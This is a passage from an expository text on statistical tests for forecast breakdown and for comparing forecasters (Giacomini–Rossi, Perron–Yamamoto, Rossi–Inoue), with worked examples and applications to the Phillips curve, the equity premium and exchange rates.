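| The mean shifts once, halfway through 300 periods | Detects it, with lower power | Detects it, with higher power |
| The mean switches up and down every 50 periods, for 600 periods | Highest power, under the rolling scheme | Lower power |
| The noise variance rises once | Detects it | No useful power |
| The noise variance switches up and down every 50 periods | Detects it, less often | No useful power |
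| The noise variance falls | No alarm, by design | No useful power |

The coefficient test is much better than the breakdown test at detecting a single shift in the mean. For a shift of half a standard deviation with 150 periods on each side, a rough calculation suggests that the breakdown test under the fixed scheme raises an alarm about 40 percent of the time. A simple comparison of the two averages by someone who knew the date of the shift would do so about 99 percent of the time. The breakdown test's power improved when Giacomini and Rossi judged the forecasts by an asymmetric loss, as the algebra above suggests it can.

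Recurring switches produce larger average surprise losses under the rolling scheme than under the recursive scheme, because each switch makes the rolling forecasts wrong again. Suppose the mean alternates between −1 and 1 every 50 periods and the window is also 50 periods long. Just after a switch, every observation in the window comes from the old regime, so the forecast is off by 2 and the expected surprise loss is 4. Towards the end of the regime, the forecast is nearly right, but the remaining old observations inflate the in-sample loss, so the surprise loss is slightly negative. The average over a full regime is about 0.67. The recursive scheme would instead settle on a mean near zero. Its forecasts and its in-sample fit would both be off by about 1 in every period, so the surprise losses would nearly vanish.

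Another simulation changes the form of the relationship as well as the mean. Over 400 periods, the mean is at one level for the first quarter and another for the second, and then the outcome depends on a new predictor. The breakdown test still has lower power than Elliott and Müller's test, but the gap is much smaller than for a single shift in the mean.

In their power results for the breakdown test, Giacomini and Rossi always end the first estimation window exactly where the first change occurs. They describe this as the worst case for a forecaster, but Perron and Yamamoto point out that it is the best case for the test, so the results overstate the test's power when the change comes at other times.

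The swings in actual unemployment were enough to make Elliott and Müller's test reject in every history, so rejections from both tests don't establish that a changed slope caused a breakdown. The unstable predictor could have caused the rejection from Elliott and Müller's test, and noisier outcomes could have caused the other.

### Predicting the next breakdown

Past surprise losses may help to forecast future ones. If turbulent months cluster, for example, a large surprise loss this month makes another more likely next month. Giacomini and Rossi propose a regression that uses such patterns:

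surprise loss at t + h = δ₀ + δ₁ × (something known at t) + error

Here h is the forecast horizon. The explanatory variable can be an earlier surprise loss, a business-cycle indicator, an interest rate, stock-market volatility or several of these. A Wald test checks jointly whether all the coefficients, including δ₀, are zero. A rejection can therefore come from δ₀ alone, which would mean that surprise losses were high on average but the chosen variables did not predict when they would be high.

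Every surprise loss contains an estimated baseline, which affects the standard errors. If the volatility and correlation of the losses are unrelated to the explanatory variables, only the standard error of δ₀ needs adjusting for the forecasting scheme. Otherwise, the covariances between δ₀ and the other coefficients need adjusting too.

Suppose the estimates are δ₀ = −0.2 and δ₁ = 0.3, and the explanatory variable is an index of market volatility. When the index is 0, the predicted surprise loss is −0.2, which is no cause for concern. When the index is 2, it is 0.4. If the standard error of that prediction is 0.15, the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent band is 0.4 − 1.645 × 0.15, or about 0.15. The whole band is above zero, which is evidence that the model forecasts worse than its in-sample fit would suggest when volatility is this high.

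The regression is also a forecasting model, so its coefficients can shift too. It is also subject to the selection problem that Hansen described, because an analyst who tries many indicators will find one that happens to match the past surprises. Its warning is more convincing if the analyst chose the indicator beforehand or checked it on surprise losses left out of the estimation.

### The Phillips curve

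The Phillips curve relates inflation to unemployment, and the Federal Reserve has long used it as a guide to policy. Fisher, Liu and Zhou found in *When Can We Forecast Inflation?* (2002) that the curve gave good forecasts of inflation a year ahead in 1977–84 but not in 1993–2000. Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to a version that predicts the change in inflation from recent unemployment and recent changes in inflation. They tried five ways of choosing how many past months or quarters to include, and used the rolling scheme and squared error throughout.

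They ran the test on two sets of data. The real-time data are the figures policymakers had at the time, before statisticians revised them. These are quarterly and run from 1978 to 2001, with an estimation window of 60 quarters, so the first forecasts date from 1993. The revised data are monthly and cover 546 months, with an estimation window of 241 months, or about twenty years. The table gives the range of p-values over the five specifications. A p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as high as the one observed if nothing had changed.

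| Forecast horizon | Real-time data | Revised data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | not available | 0.004 to 0.039 |
| 3 months | below 0.001 in one specification, 0.45 to 0.87 in four | 0.26 to 0.52 |
| 12 months | 0.002 or lower | 0.11 to 0.95 |

The real-time data give strong evidence of a breakdown in forecasts made a year ahead. The revised data give no evidence of one at that horizon, but some evidence of a breakdown in forecasts made one month ahead. Data revisions may not explain the difference, because the two exercises also use different periods, frequencies and window lengths.

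The p-values make both findings look stronger than they are. The draft reports 95 real-time forecasts, but 1978 through 2001 has only about 96 quarters. After the first 60, about 35 are left, so 95 is probably the length of the whole record. Year-ahead forecasts made every quarter also overlap, so 35 of them cover only eight or nine separate years, too few to estimate a long-run variance well.

The one-month results on revised data have a different weakness, which is that their p-values come from the version of the test without the overfitting correction. If the errors were normal and the losses independent, the correction would raise the p-value from 0.004 to about 0.01 for the smallest specification, which has three coefficients, and from 0.039 to about 0.2 for the largest, which has seven. Inflation errors are probably more erratic than this assumes, which would make the correction matter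 less, but the evidence from the larger specifications is still fragile.

To look for causes, Giacomini and Rossi regressed the surprise losses on the volatility of inflation over the previous 241 months and on estimates of how the Federal Reserve set interest rates. These estimates, also made over a moving window of 241 months, measured how strongly the Fed responded to expected inflation and to economic slack, and how gradually it changed rates.

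Federal Reserve behaviour could matter because forecasters estimate the Phillips curve under a particular policy. Rossi connects this with the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a change in policy alters how people make decisions, which changes the coefficients of models that summarize those decisions. She adds that when a central bank removes predictable movements in inflation, it also removes what a forecasting model would have predicted. If the bank raises interest rates whenever low unemployment threatens to raise inflation, the inflation may not occur, and unemployment will look like a useless predictor.

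At the twelve-month horizon, surprise losses were lower when past inflation had been more volatile and when the Federal Reserve had changed interest rates more gradually. At one month, they were higher when the Federal Reserve had responded more strongly to slack, and mostly lower when past inflation had been more volatile. At three months, only inflation volatility mattered. Giacomini and Rossi call the joint evidence from the three policy variables strong at one and twelve months. All ten p-values behind that judgement are below 0.10, and three are below 0.05.

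Part of the relationship between volatility and surprise losses is probably built into the calculation. The volatility measure and the estimation window both cover the previous 241 months, so a turbulent past raises the in-sample loss and lowers every surprise loss measured against it. The sign on volatility therefore doesn't mean that the Phillips curve forecast better in turbulent times. The policy estimates are also uncertain, but the standard error formula treats them as observed data.

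Finally, Giacomini and Rossi plotted the year-ahead surprise losses that the regression predicted for each month, with a 95 percent band. The plot indicates breakdowns while Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve, from 1979 to 1987, and none after Alan Greenspan took over. Volcker raised interest rates steeply to end the inflation of the 1970s, so a breakdown in those years is unsurprising. The baseline for the Volcker years came mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. The baseline for the Greenspan years included the 1970s and Volcker's disinflation, which made the test easier to pass.

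This contradicts the real-time results, in which the forecasts that broke down all date from Greenspan's tenure, and the draft doesn't reconcile the two. The plot also doesn't show how useful the Phillips curve was, since a model can forecast poorly in a calm period and still beat a baseline from a volatile one. The regression used the whole record to estimate its coefficients, so the plot describes past breakdowns, and nobody could have drawn it in 1979 as a warning.

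### Whether to replace the model

Giacomini and Rossi conclude that, for a point forecast judged by a symmetric loss, a rejection alone does not show what to do. If the noise variance has risen from 1 to 1.25 and the slope is unchanged, the best forecast is the same as before, so replacing the model would take effort and add estimation error without improving anything. If the test rejects because the slope has shifted by 0.5, the model needs new coefficients.

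A forecaster who also states a range has to widen it in both cases. A 95 percent range built for a noise variance of 1 extends 1.96 either side of the forecast. When the errors have a variance of 1.25, that range contains the outcome only about 92 percent of the time, and a 95 percent range has to extend about 2.19 on each side. If noisier outcomes are the cause, widening the range is enough. If the slope has shifted, the forecaster needs the wider range until the model is re-estimated, and can then narrow it again.

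Rossi observes that many macroeconomic models assume constant volatility, whereas models of financial returns usually let it vary. A forecaster can therefore keep the equation for the point forecast and replace only the part of the model that describes the forecast's uncertainty.

Under an asymmetric loss, the best point forecast depends on the variance too. Suppose a central bank uses the linex loss, which grows roughly exponentially when inflation turns out higher than forecast and roughly linearly when it turns out lower. In the standard version with normal errors, the best forecast is expected inflation plus half the noise variance. If the variance rises from 1 to 1.25, the best forecast rises by 0.125, even though expected inflation hasn't changed. Under such a loss, a rejection is evidence against the forecasts, whatever caused it.

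If overfitting caused the rejection, the world has not changed, and refitting the model to a newer sample of the same length would produce the same problem. The forecaster could use a smaller model, or keep the current one and quote its out-of-sample loss as its expected accuracy, as they should have done from the start.

Re-estimating can also make forecasts worse at first, even after a real shift. With a unit-variance predictor and noise variance of 1, a slope estimated from n new months adds about 1/n to the expected loss. If the forecaster knew the old slope exactly, keeping it after the slope shifts by d adds d². The new estimate is therefore better after about four months if the shift is 0.5, but only after about a hundred if it is 0.1.

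That calculation assumes the forecaster uses only months from after the change. If half of a 100-month window comes from before a shift of 0.5 in the slope, the estimated slope will be about halfway between the old and new values. The 0.25 gap adds about 0.06 to the expected loss, compared with 0.02 from using only the 50 new months. To discard the right months, the forecaster has to know when the slope changed.

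## Choosing the date that divides past from present

The breakdown test also depends on the date that separates the m baseline months from the period under test. Somebody forecasting today can naturally use the latest observation as the dividing date. Somebody checking a finished record has no such natural date, and Perron and Yamamoto point out that the choice is then circular, because the model should be stable up to month m, but the analyst is running the test to find out when the model was stable.

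### What a wrong date costs

The fixed-scheme test is in effect a test for a change in the mean loss at month m. If the change happened at some other time, one of the two averages mixes losses from before and after it, which shrinks the difference between the averages.

Suppose a record has 200 monthly losses, and the expected loss rises from 1.0 to 1.5 after month 100 because the outcomes become noisier. For simplicity, the losses are independent and have a variance of 2 throughout.

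| Dividing month | Average before | Average after | Expected statistic | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 42% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 80% |
| 150 | 1.17 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 42% |

An error of 50 months in either direction roughly halves the chance of detecting the change.

Perron and Yamamoto found a similar effect in simulations with 150 months of data, in which the noise variance rose halfway through. At the smallest rise they tried, the breakdown test detected the change 98 percent of the time when the first window ended at month 40, but only 77 percent of the time when it ended at month 100. Month 100 is closer to the actual change, but it leaves only 50 forecasts to score, all from the noisier period, which probably explains the lower detection rate.

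### Detecting with one scheme and forecasting with another

Perron and Yamamoto advise testing with a fixed window partly because, as shown earlier, rolling and recursive baselines come to include the higher losses that follow a breakdown. Rolling and recursive forecasts also adapt when a coefficient changes, which makes them more accurate but makes the breakdown even harder to detect.

Consider a forecaster who estimates only a mean. The noise variance is 1, the true mean rises by 1 after month 100, and the estimation window is 50 months long (for the recursive scheme, it starts at month 1 and keeps growing). Leaving out estimation error, Perron and Yamamoto's formulas give these average losses:

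| Scheme | Months 51–100 | Months 101–150 | Months 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Recursive | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Rolling | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The fixed forecasts are off by 1 in every month after the change, so their loss stays at 2.0. The rolling window gradually replaces old months with new ones and contains only new ones by month 151. An analyst who compared the last 50 rolling forecasts with the 50 before the change would find no difference.

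The excess loss over the 100 months after the change adds up to about 17 under the rolling scheme, 50 under the recursive scheme and 100 under the fixed scheme. The rolling scheme therefore forecasts best here but makes the change hardest to detect. If the noise variance changes instead, the best coefficients do not change, so the losses rise by the same amount under all three schemes and only the baselines differ.

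An auditor can avoid the conflict by leaving the forecaster's own scheme alone and computing a second set of forecasts with a fixed window. But a rejection based on the second set means only that a model estimated once, long ago, has become less accurate. The forecaster may have adapted years ago and may now be forecasting as well as ever.

Someone who only wants good forecasts may not need to detect breaks. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, studied a forecaster who watches for a break and then combines a model estimated on all the data with one estimated only on the data since the break. They compared this with simpler methods that need no detection, such as rolling windows, averaging forecasts over every possible window, and giving recent data more weight. No method was always best, either in their simulations or in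 their tests on many British and American series. Monitoring improved forecasts only slightly, so they preferred the simpler methods.

### When a larger break is harder to detect

A test should detect large breaks more often than small ones, but Perron and Yamamoto found that the breakdown test can become less likely to detect a break as the break gets larger. This problem, called non-monotonic power, arises most easily when the record contains more than one break.

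In one simulation, the mean of the outcome is −b for 50 months, +b for the next 50 and −b again for the last 50. The forecaster estimates only a mean and uses the fixed scheme. If the analyst puts the dividing line at month 100, the estimation window contains equal numbers of low and high months, so the forecast is about zero. It misses the mean by b in every month, so the expected loss is 1 + b² on both sides of the line, however large b is. The test signaled a breakdown between 6 and 17 percent of the time, even when b was ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

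If the line is at month 40 instead, the forecast is about −b, which is right for the first and last 50 months. In the middle 50, it is wrong by 2b, so the expected loss rises to 1 + 4b². The average loss is therefore much higher after the line than before it. For a moderate shift, with b equal to 1, the test rejected 98.7 percent of the time. But when b was 5, it never rejected in 1,000 simulated histories, even though the gap in average loss was larger.

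The standard error causes this. The average surprise grows in proportion to b², but so does the spread of the losses, which are now huge for 50 months and small for the rest. If the analyst treated the losses as independent, the statistic would level off at about 4.9 as b grew, still well above the threshold of 1.645. But the robust variance estimator described earlier also adds the covariances between neighbouring losses. A long run of huge losses followed by a long run of small ones looks like extremely strong correlation, so the usual data-driven rule includes more of them. By a rough calculation, the estimated variance is then about 20 times too large, and the statistic levels off at about 1.1, below the threshold. When b is only 1, chance variation in the losses partly masks the pattern, so the estimate is inflated much less.

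Another cause affects models that use last month's outcome as a predictor, as most inflation models do. Suppose the mean shifts once, and half of the estimation window comes from before the shift and half from after it. Consecutive outcomes are then positively correlated across the window because it spans two levels, so least squares gives last month's outcome too much weight. If the noise variance is 1 and the outcomes are otherwise independent, the true weight is zero, but the estimated weight is 0.2 for a shift of 1, 0.86 for a shift of 5 and 0.96 for a shift of 10.

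With a weight near one, the forecast is close to last month's outcome, so it misses the shift badly in the month it happens and is roughly right afterwards. In the half-and-half window with a shift of 5, the expected loss is about 1.9, compared with about 7.3 for a forecaster who estimated only a mean. The shift shows up as a single extreme month, which a test for a lasting change in the average will usually miss. Perron and Yamamoto therefore advise against rolling and recursive schemes for any of their tests when the model includes past outcomes. A fixed window avoids the problem only if it ends before the break.

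### Searching over dates

Since the analyst doesn't know the right date, the obvious remedy is to try many. Perron and Yamamoto examined several ways of doing this, all starting from the fixed scheme.

The simplest method is to compute the breakdown statistic for every dividing month in, say, the middle 60 percent of the record and keep the largest in absolute value. The largest of many statistics tends to be high even when nothing has changed, so it needs a higher threshold. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) gives a two-sided 5 percent threshold of about 2.70 for that range, instead of the usual 1.96. This method still divides the record into only two parts, so if there are two breaks, at least one part mixes different periods.

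Perron and Yamamoto's double sup-Wald test divides the record into three parts.

1. Choose a short first window that is just long enough to estimate the model.
2. Compute the losses on all the later months.
3. For every possible date within those losses, except the first and last 10 percent, measure how much better two separate averages fit the losses than one average does. Divide by the long-run variance and keep the largest result.
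4. Lengthen the first window by one month and repeat, up to a chosen limit.
5. Take the largest result over all the windows.

In the example with two breaks, this procedure eventually tries a window that ends at month 50 and a split at month 100. The losses on either side of that split are steady, so there are no long runs to inflate the variance estimate, and the difference in averages stands out. The threshold is about 12.8 if the range of windows covers a quarter of the initial number of forecasts and 14.3 if it covers half, compared with 3.84 for a squared statistic at a single known date.

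The total-loss tests join the in-sample and out-of-sample losses into one series, so they use more of the data. For each dividing month between 15 and 85 percent of the way through the record, the analyst tests the joined series for a change in its average, then takes the largest result. One version looks for a single change, while the other allows up to five. Searching over dividing months doesn't raise the threshold for these tests because, in large samples with no change, the joined series is the same whatever the dividing month, so the test result is the same for every month.

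The table gives the percentage of simulated histories in which each test raised an alarm when the mean alternated between −b and +b. The forecaster estimates only a mean, using a fixed scheme, and every test uses the robust variance estimator with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Test | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2.5 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown test, line at month 40 | 9.0 | 47.6 | 98.7 | 37.6 | 0.0 |
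| Breakdown test, line at month 100 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| Largest breakdown statistic, middle 60% | 11.1 | 43.8 | 95.5 | 28.2 | 44.1 |
| Double sup-Wald | 8.3 | 43.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Total loss, one change | 6.9 | 19.3 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 76.2 |
| Total loss, up to five changes | 8.1 | 67.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Across all of Perron and Yamamoto's designs, only the double sup-Wald test and the total-loss test for up to five changes had power that always rose with the size of the break, and only under the fixed scheme. They recommend using the total-loss test first because it is usually better at detecting small changes.

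Both tests raise too many false alarms in records of realistic length. In Perron and Yamamoto's simulations with 150 months of independent random noise, the total-loss test raised false alarms 8 to 11 percent of the time, and the double sup-Wald test did so about 20 percent of the time when the range of windows was very wide. Losses from economic forecasts are often strongly correlated over time, which usually makes the problem worse. The tests also respond to improvements, so an analyst has to check the direction of the change before calling it a breakdown.

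### Stocks and inflation

Perron and Yamamoto applied the tests to the American equity premium, the expected return on stocks above the yield on government bonds, from 1980 to 2017. Their measure of the premium rose sharply around the financial crisis of 2007–08. They predicted the premium up to a year ahead from the ratio of dividends to stock prices. For the original breakdown test, they tried two dividing dates, one at the start of the crisis and the other just before the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to near zero. Few analysts would have chosen dates this well without hindsight.

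With this simple model and a fixed window, every test based on the original statistic at those two dates gave some evidence of a change. When Perron and Yamamoto added the current premium as a predictor, the original test rejected in only three of eight cases at the 5 percent level, while the double sup-Wald and total-loss tests rejected at the 1 percent level at every horizon. Under the rolling and recursive schemes, the double sup-Wald test did not detect a change in the larger model, as expected from the analysis of past outcomes. But the equity premium moves slowly, so its forecast losses are strongly correlated, and the simulations with independent noise give little guidance on how many false alarms to expect.

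Their other application was the Phillips curve, using monthly data available to forecasters at the time, from 1959 to 2018. They divided the data either at 241 months, as Giacomini and Rossi did, or in 1984, when a long calm period for the American economy began. Under the fixed scheme, none of the 16 breakdown statistics exceeded 1.2. The double sup-Wald and total-loss tests all rejected at the 1 percent level.

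One test takes the largest breakdown statistic over a range of dividing dates. It rejected at the 1 percent level at every horizon when the search covered the middle 60 percent of the record, but gave no rejections when it covered the middle 40 percent. The total-loss statistic was several times larger for up to five changes than for one, which suggests more than one break. A turbulent period between calmer ones would explain why a single before-and-after comparison found so little evidence of breakdown.

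### Reporting only the favourable window

An analyst's choice of window can change the result. Rossi and Inoue list studies of exchange rates that used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months, usually without reporting any others. A researcher may have tried many windows and published the one that made the model look best. A researcher who tried only one may have happened to pick a window that hides a real result.

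In simulations with 200 observations, Rossi and Inoue found that a researcher who tried every window length from 30 to 170 observations and reported the best one would get a falsely significant result between 17.5 and 25.3 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent. Trying only five windows gave a rate of 13 to 14.5 percent. Five independent tests would have given about 23 percent, but tests with different windows share much of their data. A longer record doesn't help, since the rate for comparing two separate models was still about 26 percent in their large-sample calculation. Their tests mostly compare a model with a rival or check whether its forecasts are unbiased, but breakdown tests have the same problem.

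A test that uses a single arbitrary window can miss a real difference in accuracy between two models. In one simulation, one model was more accurate up to observation 160, and after that the two were equally accurate. With a window of 20 observations, the test detected the difference 90 percent of the time. With a window of 160, it detected the difference only 6 percent of the time, because the only observations left to forecast were the last 40, when the models were equally accurate.

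Rossi and Inoue compute the statistic for every window in a wide range, then use either the largest value or the average, with a threshold that accounts for trying many windows. They recommend windows from 15 to 85 percent of the record, and they fix the range in advance because a researcher could also pick a range that gives a favourable result. For a two-sided comparison of two separate models, the 5 percent threshold is 2.754 for the largest absolute value and 1.739 for the average absolute value. The second is below the 1.96 used for a single window because averaging smooths out the extremes. In the simulation with the late change, the largest value detected the difference 65 percent of the time and the average 39 percent of the time. Both did worse than the best single window but much better than the worst.

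Rossi and Inoue then checked whether economic models could predict monthly exchange rates better than a forecast of no change, using data from 1973 to 2008. One model used differences in interest rates, and the other used differences in inflation and output. With a single window of 120 months, the economic model beat the no-change forecast in 4 of 17 combinations of model and country. With the largest test statistic over all windows, it did so in 13. Rossi and Inoue conclude that the evidence for predictability is stronger than earlier studies had found, but the average over all windows gave only 4 successes. The models did best with short windows, as would happen if the relationships held only for a while, but a forecaster choosing a window beforehand would not have known that short ones would do best.

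### Setting the false-alarm rate by its cost

All these thresholds aim at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, but nothing in statistics requires that figure. In *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy* (2019), Chiu, Hayes and colleagues argue that central banks should choose the rate by weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed break. They wrote the paper partly at the Bank of England, which had only about 30 quarterly forecast errors almost ten years after the Great Recession. Because the errors were few and correlated, a conventional test could easily miss a real break for years.

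Their method treats the test as a decision about whether to change the model. The Bank can change a model that was working, or keep one that has stopped working. With a false-alarm rate α and power P(α), the expected cost of the two mistakes is

α × cost of a false alarm + (1 − P(α)) × cost of a missed break

Raising α makes false alarms more common and missed breaks rarer. The best α is the point where raising it slightly would add as much harm from false alarms as it would prevent from missed breaks.

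Suppose the test statistic has an expected value of 1.5 when there is a break. A shift in bias of just under half a standard deviation would produce roughly this value with 30 quarterly errors, if the correlation between errors halved with each quarter separating them and the analyst knew the old bias exactly. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test misses the break 56 percent of the time. If both mistakes are equally bad and a break is as likely as not, the best threshold is 0.75, which gives a 23 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no break and the same chance of a miss when there is one. The usual 5 percent would be right only if a false alarm were nearly four times as bad as a missed break, or if breaks were about a quarter as common as stability. With four times as many errors, the expected statistic doubles to 3 and the best false-alarm rate falls to about 7 percent, so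 using 5 percent does much less harm in long records.

Chiu and colleagues measure the harm from a break by the bias it would add to the forecasts policymakers care about most. A shift in the productivity forecast, for instance, may matter mainly because it makes the wage and inflation forecasts wrong. They therefore analyse several series together and use the covariance between the series' forecast errors, which also gives the test more power. They test for a change in the average error instead of the average squared error, because a bias is easier to trace to a particular model or judgement.

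In simulations by Chiu and colleagues, the method did better than the standard procedure in most scenarios, and they then applied it to the Bank's own forecasts. It detects breaks sooner but raises more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much weight the Bank gives to late detection and to false alarms, which they acknowledge is a matter of the decision-maker's preferences. An analyst who set those weights after seeing the forecast errors could reach almost any verdict, just as one could by choosing the window.

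## The fluctuation test: which forecaster is better, and when

The breakdown test compares a forecaster with its own past. To choose between two forecasters, the analyst instead studies the loss difference, one forecaster's loss minus the other's on the same event. If forecaster A misses inflation by 1 point in some month and forecaster B misses it by 0.5, their squared-error losses are 1 and 0.25, so A's loss minus B's is 0.75. In the examples below, a positive difference favours B.

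### Equal accuracy on average

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. Its null hypothesis is that the expected loss difference is zero, and its statistic is

t = √n × (average loss difference) / σ̂

where n is the number of forecasts and σ̂² is an estimate of the long-run variance of the loss differences. In a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the analyst rejects equal accuracy when t is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The test needs only the two lists of losses, so it works for surveys and personal judgement as well as for equations.

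"Equal accuracy" can mean two things when the forecasts come from estimated models. Suppose model B is model A plus a useless predictor, whose true coefficient is zero. With the true coefficients, the two models would give identical forecasts, but B has to estimate the extra one. With 50 months of data, the error in that estimate adds about 2 percent of the noise variance to B's expected loss. Kenneth West's 1996 framework compares the models at their ideal coefficients, so A and B are equal. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White's 2006 framework compares the forecasts actually made, so A is better. Rossi considers the first comparison useful mainly to researchers who want to know which model describes the economy, and the second to people who have to use the forecasts. The second requires a fixed or rolling estimation window, because estimation error would fade as a growing window added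 data.

Under either framework, if the better forecaster changes partway through the record, the loss differences can cancel out in the average. Suppose the record has 100 monthly forecasts. A's expected loss is 0.4 lower than B's in the first 50 months and 0.4 higher in the last 50, and each month's loss difference includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.7. The expected average difference is zero, so t will usually be close to zero. Someone who sees "no significant difference" might keep using A, although B has been better for the last 50 months.

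### Following the difference through time

Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, replace the single average with a series of averages over moving windows. If w is the number of months in a window, the fluctuation statistic for the window centred on month t is

F(t) = √w × (average loss difference in the window) / σ̂

The null hypothesis is that the two forecasters have the same expected loss at every date. The analyst plots F(t) for every window and rejects the null hypothesis if the path crosses an upper or lower boundary at any point.

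Each point on the path is like a Diebold–Mariano statistic for one window, but a threshold of 1.96 would be too low because the path has many chances to cross it. A record of 100 monthly forecasts, for example, contains 71 windows of 30 months. When the null hypothesis is true and the record is long, the path behaves like the change in a random walk over a sliding interval. How far it usually strays from zero depends only on the ratio of the window to the record, w/n. Giacomini and Rossi (2007) simulated 8,000 such paths for each ratio in an earlier draft, *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, and set the boundary at the height that only 5 percent of them exceeded. Short windows need a higher boundary because a record contains more separate short windows than long ones.

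The path can cross the boundary even if the same forecaster was better throughout. If B were better by the same amount in every month, the path would sit on one side of zero and might cross the boundary on that side. The analyst has to look at the plot to see whether the better forecaster changed.

The plot also blurs the timing of changes in the ranking. With a 30-month window, the value plotted at month 20 averages months 6 to 35. The last value is plotted 15 months before the end of the record, so a recent change affects only the last part of the path, and does so gradually.

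### Window length and the variance estimate

In the example, the expected average difference is 0.4 in absolute value for any 30-month window that lies entirely in one half of the record. The path therefore peaks at about √30 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 3.13. The 5 percent boundary for w/n = 0.3 is 3.012, so the path crosses it, first in A's favour and later in B's.

This assumes that the analyst knows the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7. If the analyst instead estimates it from the spread of the loss differences around their average over the whole record, the estimate includes the reversal as well as the noise. The estimated variance is then 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65, so the standard deviation is 0.81 and the peak falls to 2.72, below even the 10 percent boundary of 2.766.

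The table repeats the calculation for each window length in the 2007 draft's table of boundaries.

| Window (of 100 months) | 5% boundary | 10% boundary | Peak with noise of 0.7 | Peak with estimate of 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.393 | 3.170 | 1.81 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 3.179 | 2.948 | 2.56 | 2.22 |
| 30 | 3.012 | 2.766 | 3.13 | 2.72 |
| 40 | 2.890 | 2.626 | 3.61 | 3.14 |
| 50 | 2.779 | 2.500 | 4.04 | 3.51 |
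| 60 | 2.634 | 2.356 | 2.95 | 2.56 |
| 70 | 2.560 | 2.252 | 2.05 | 1.78 |
| 80 | 2.433 | 2.130 | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| 90 | 2.248 | 1.950 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

A short window averages too few months for a real difference to stand out from the noise, and a long one mixes months from both halves. The best length here is 50 months because each forecaster does better for exactly 50 months, which an analyst wouldn't know in advance. Trying several lengths and reporting the best one would create the selection problem that Rossi and Inoue studied for estimation windows.

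The peaks in the table do not include random variation. For a single 30-month window entirely within one half, the probability of crossing the boundary is about 55 percent with the true standard deviation and about 37 percent with the inflated one. The path contains 42 such windows, so the probability that it crosses somewhere is considerably higher in both cases.

Implementations differ in how they estimate the variance. By default, the R function documented in Krueger's *Fluctuation test* uses the full record and ignores any correlation between months, which would give the 0.81. Estimating the variance separately within each window would keep the reversal out of most estimates, but each estimate would use only 30 observations.

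### Dating a single switch

The 2010 article also contains the one-time reversal test, which looks for a single date at which the relative performance of the two forecasters changes. The null hypothesis is the same as for the fluctuation test. For every date t between 15 and 85 percent of the way through the forecasts, the analyst computes the sum of two parts:

LM1 = n × (average loss difference)² / σ̂²

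LM2(t) = n × s × (1 − s) × (average after t − average up to t)² / σ̂²

where s is the share of the forecasts up to date t. LM1 is the square of the Diebold–Mariano statistic and measures whether one forecaster was better overall. LM2 measures whether the difference changed at t. The test statistic is the largest sum over all the dates, and the analyst rejects equal accuracy at the 5 percent level if it exceeds 9.83. The thresholds at the 10 and 1 percent levels are 8.14 and 13.48.

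In the example, LM1 is about zero, and LM2 peaks at month 50, at 100 × 0.25 × 0.8² / 0.49, or about 33. With the inflated variance of 0.65, the peak is about 25, still far above the threshold. The test is more powerful than the fluctuation test here because it uses all 100 forecasts and the record contains the pattern it is designed to detect.

After a rejection, Giacomini and Rossi compare the two parts with separate 5 percent thresholds, 3.84 for LM1 and 8.85 for the largest LM2.

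- If only LM1 exceeds its threshold, one forecaster was probably better throughout.
- If only LM2 does, the ranking changed and neither forecaster was better throughout.
- If both do, the test can't attribute the rejection to one cause.

The date with the largest LM2 is the estimated date of the switch, and the averages before and after it show which forecaster was better in each period.

This diagnosis is rough. Suppose A is better by 0.4 for 50 months and the two are equally good for the next 50. The expected average difference over the whole record is then 0.2, and LM1 and LM2 both come to about 8.2 before chance variation. LM1 is well over its threshold and LM2 is just under, so the analyst could easily conclude that A has a permanent advantage, even though the advantage ended 50 months ago.

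Rossi recommends the one-time reversal test for large, sudden changes and the fluctuation test for small, continuous ones. The reversal test suits a change with an obvious possible cause, such as a new monetary policy or a forecaster replacing their model, and it doesn't require choosing a window. The fluctuation test is more natural when the analyst has no pattern in mind, or suspects that a forecaster was better only for a period in the middle of the record.

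### Economic models against simple rivals

The 2007 draft includes a version of the fluctuation test that compares how well two models fit the data in each window, instead of how well they forecast. Giacomini and Rossi used it to compare Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters's model of the European economy, which derives its equations from economic theory, with two purely statistical models. The statistical models predict each variable from past values of all the variables, one using the previous quarter and the other the previous two. With a window of 70 quarters, the theoretical model fitted about as well as the statistical models until the early 1990s and much better after that.

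That result depended on how the trend was removed from the data. Smets and Wouters had removed a straight-line trend estimated from the whole record, which lets data from later years affect the figures for earlier ones. When Giacomini and Rossi instead estimated the trend in each window, the theoretical model's late advantage disappeared. The statistical model with two past quarters was better at all but the last few dates.

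The classic application of the fluctuation test to forecasts is exchange rates. The simplest forecast, called a random walk, is that the rate will not change. In a survey of forecasting research, Rossi concluded that this was the hardest benchmark to beat, and that success against it depended on the predictor, the horizon, the period and the evaluation method. One rival, uncovered interest parity, predicts the change in the exchange rate from the gap between two countries' interest rates. If British rates are above American ones, the pound should fall by about enough to cancel the extra interest.

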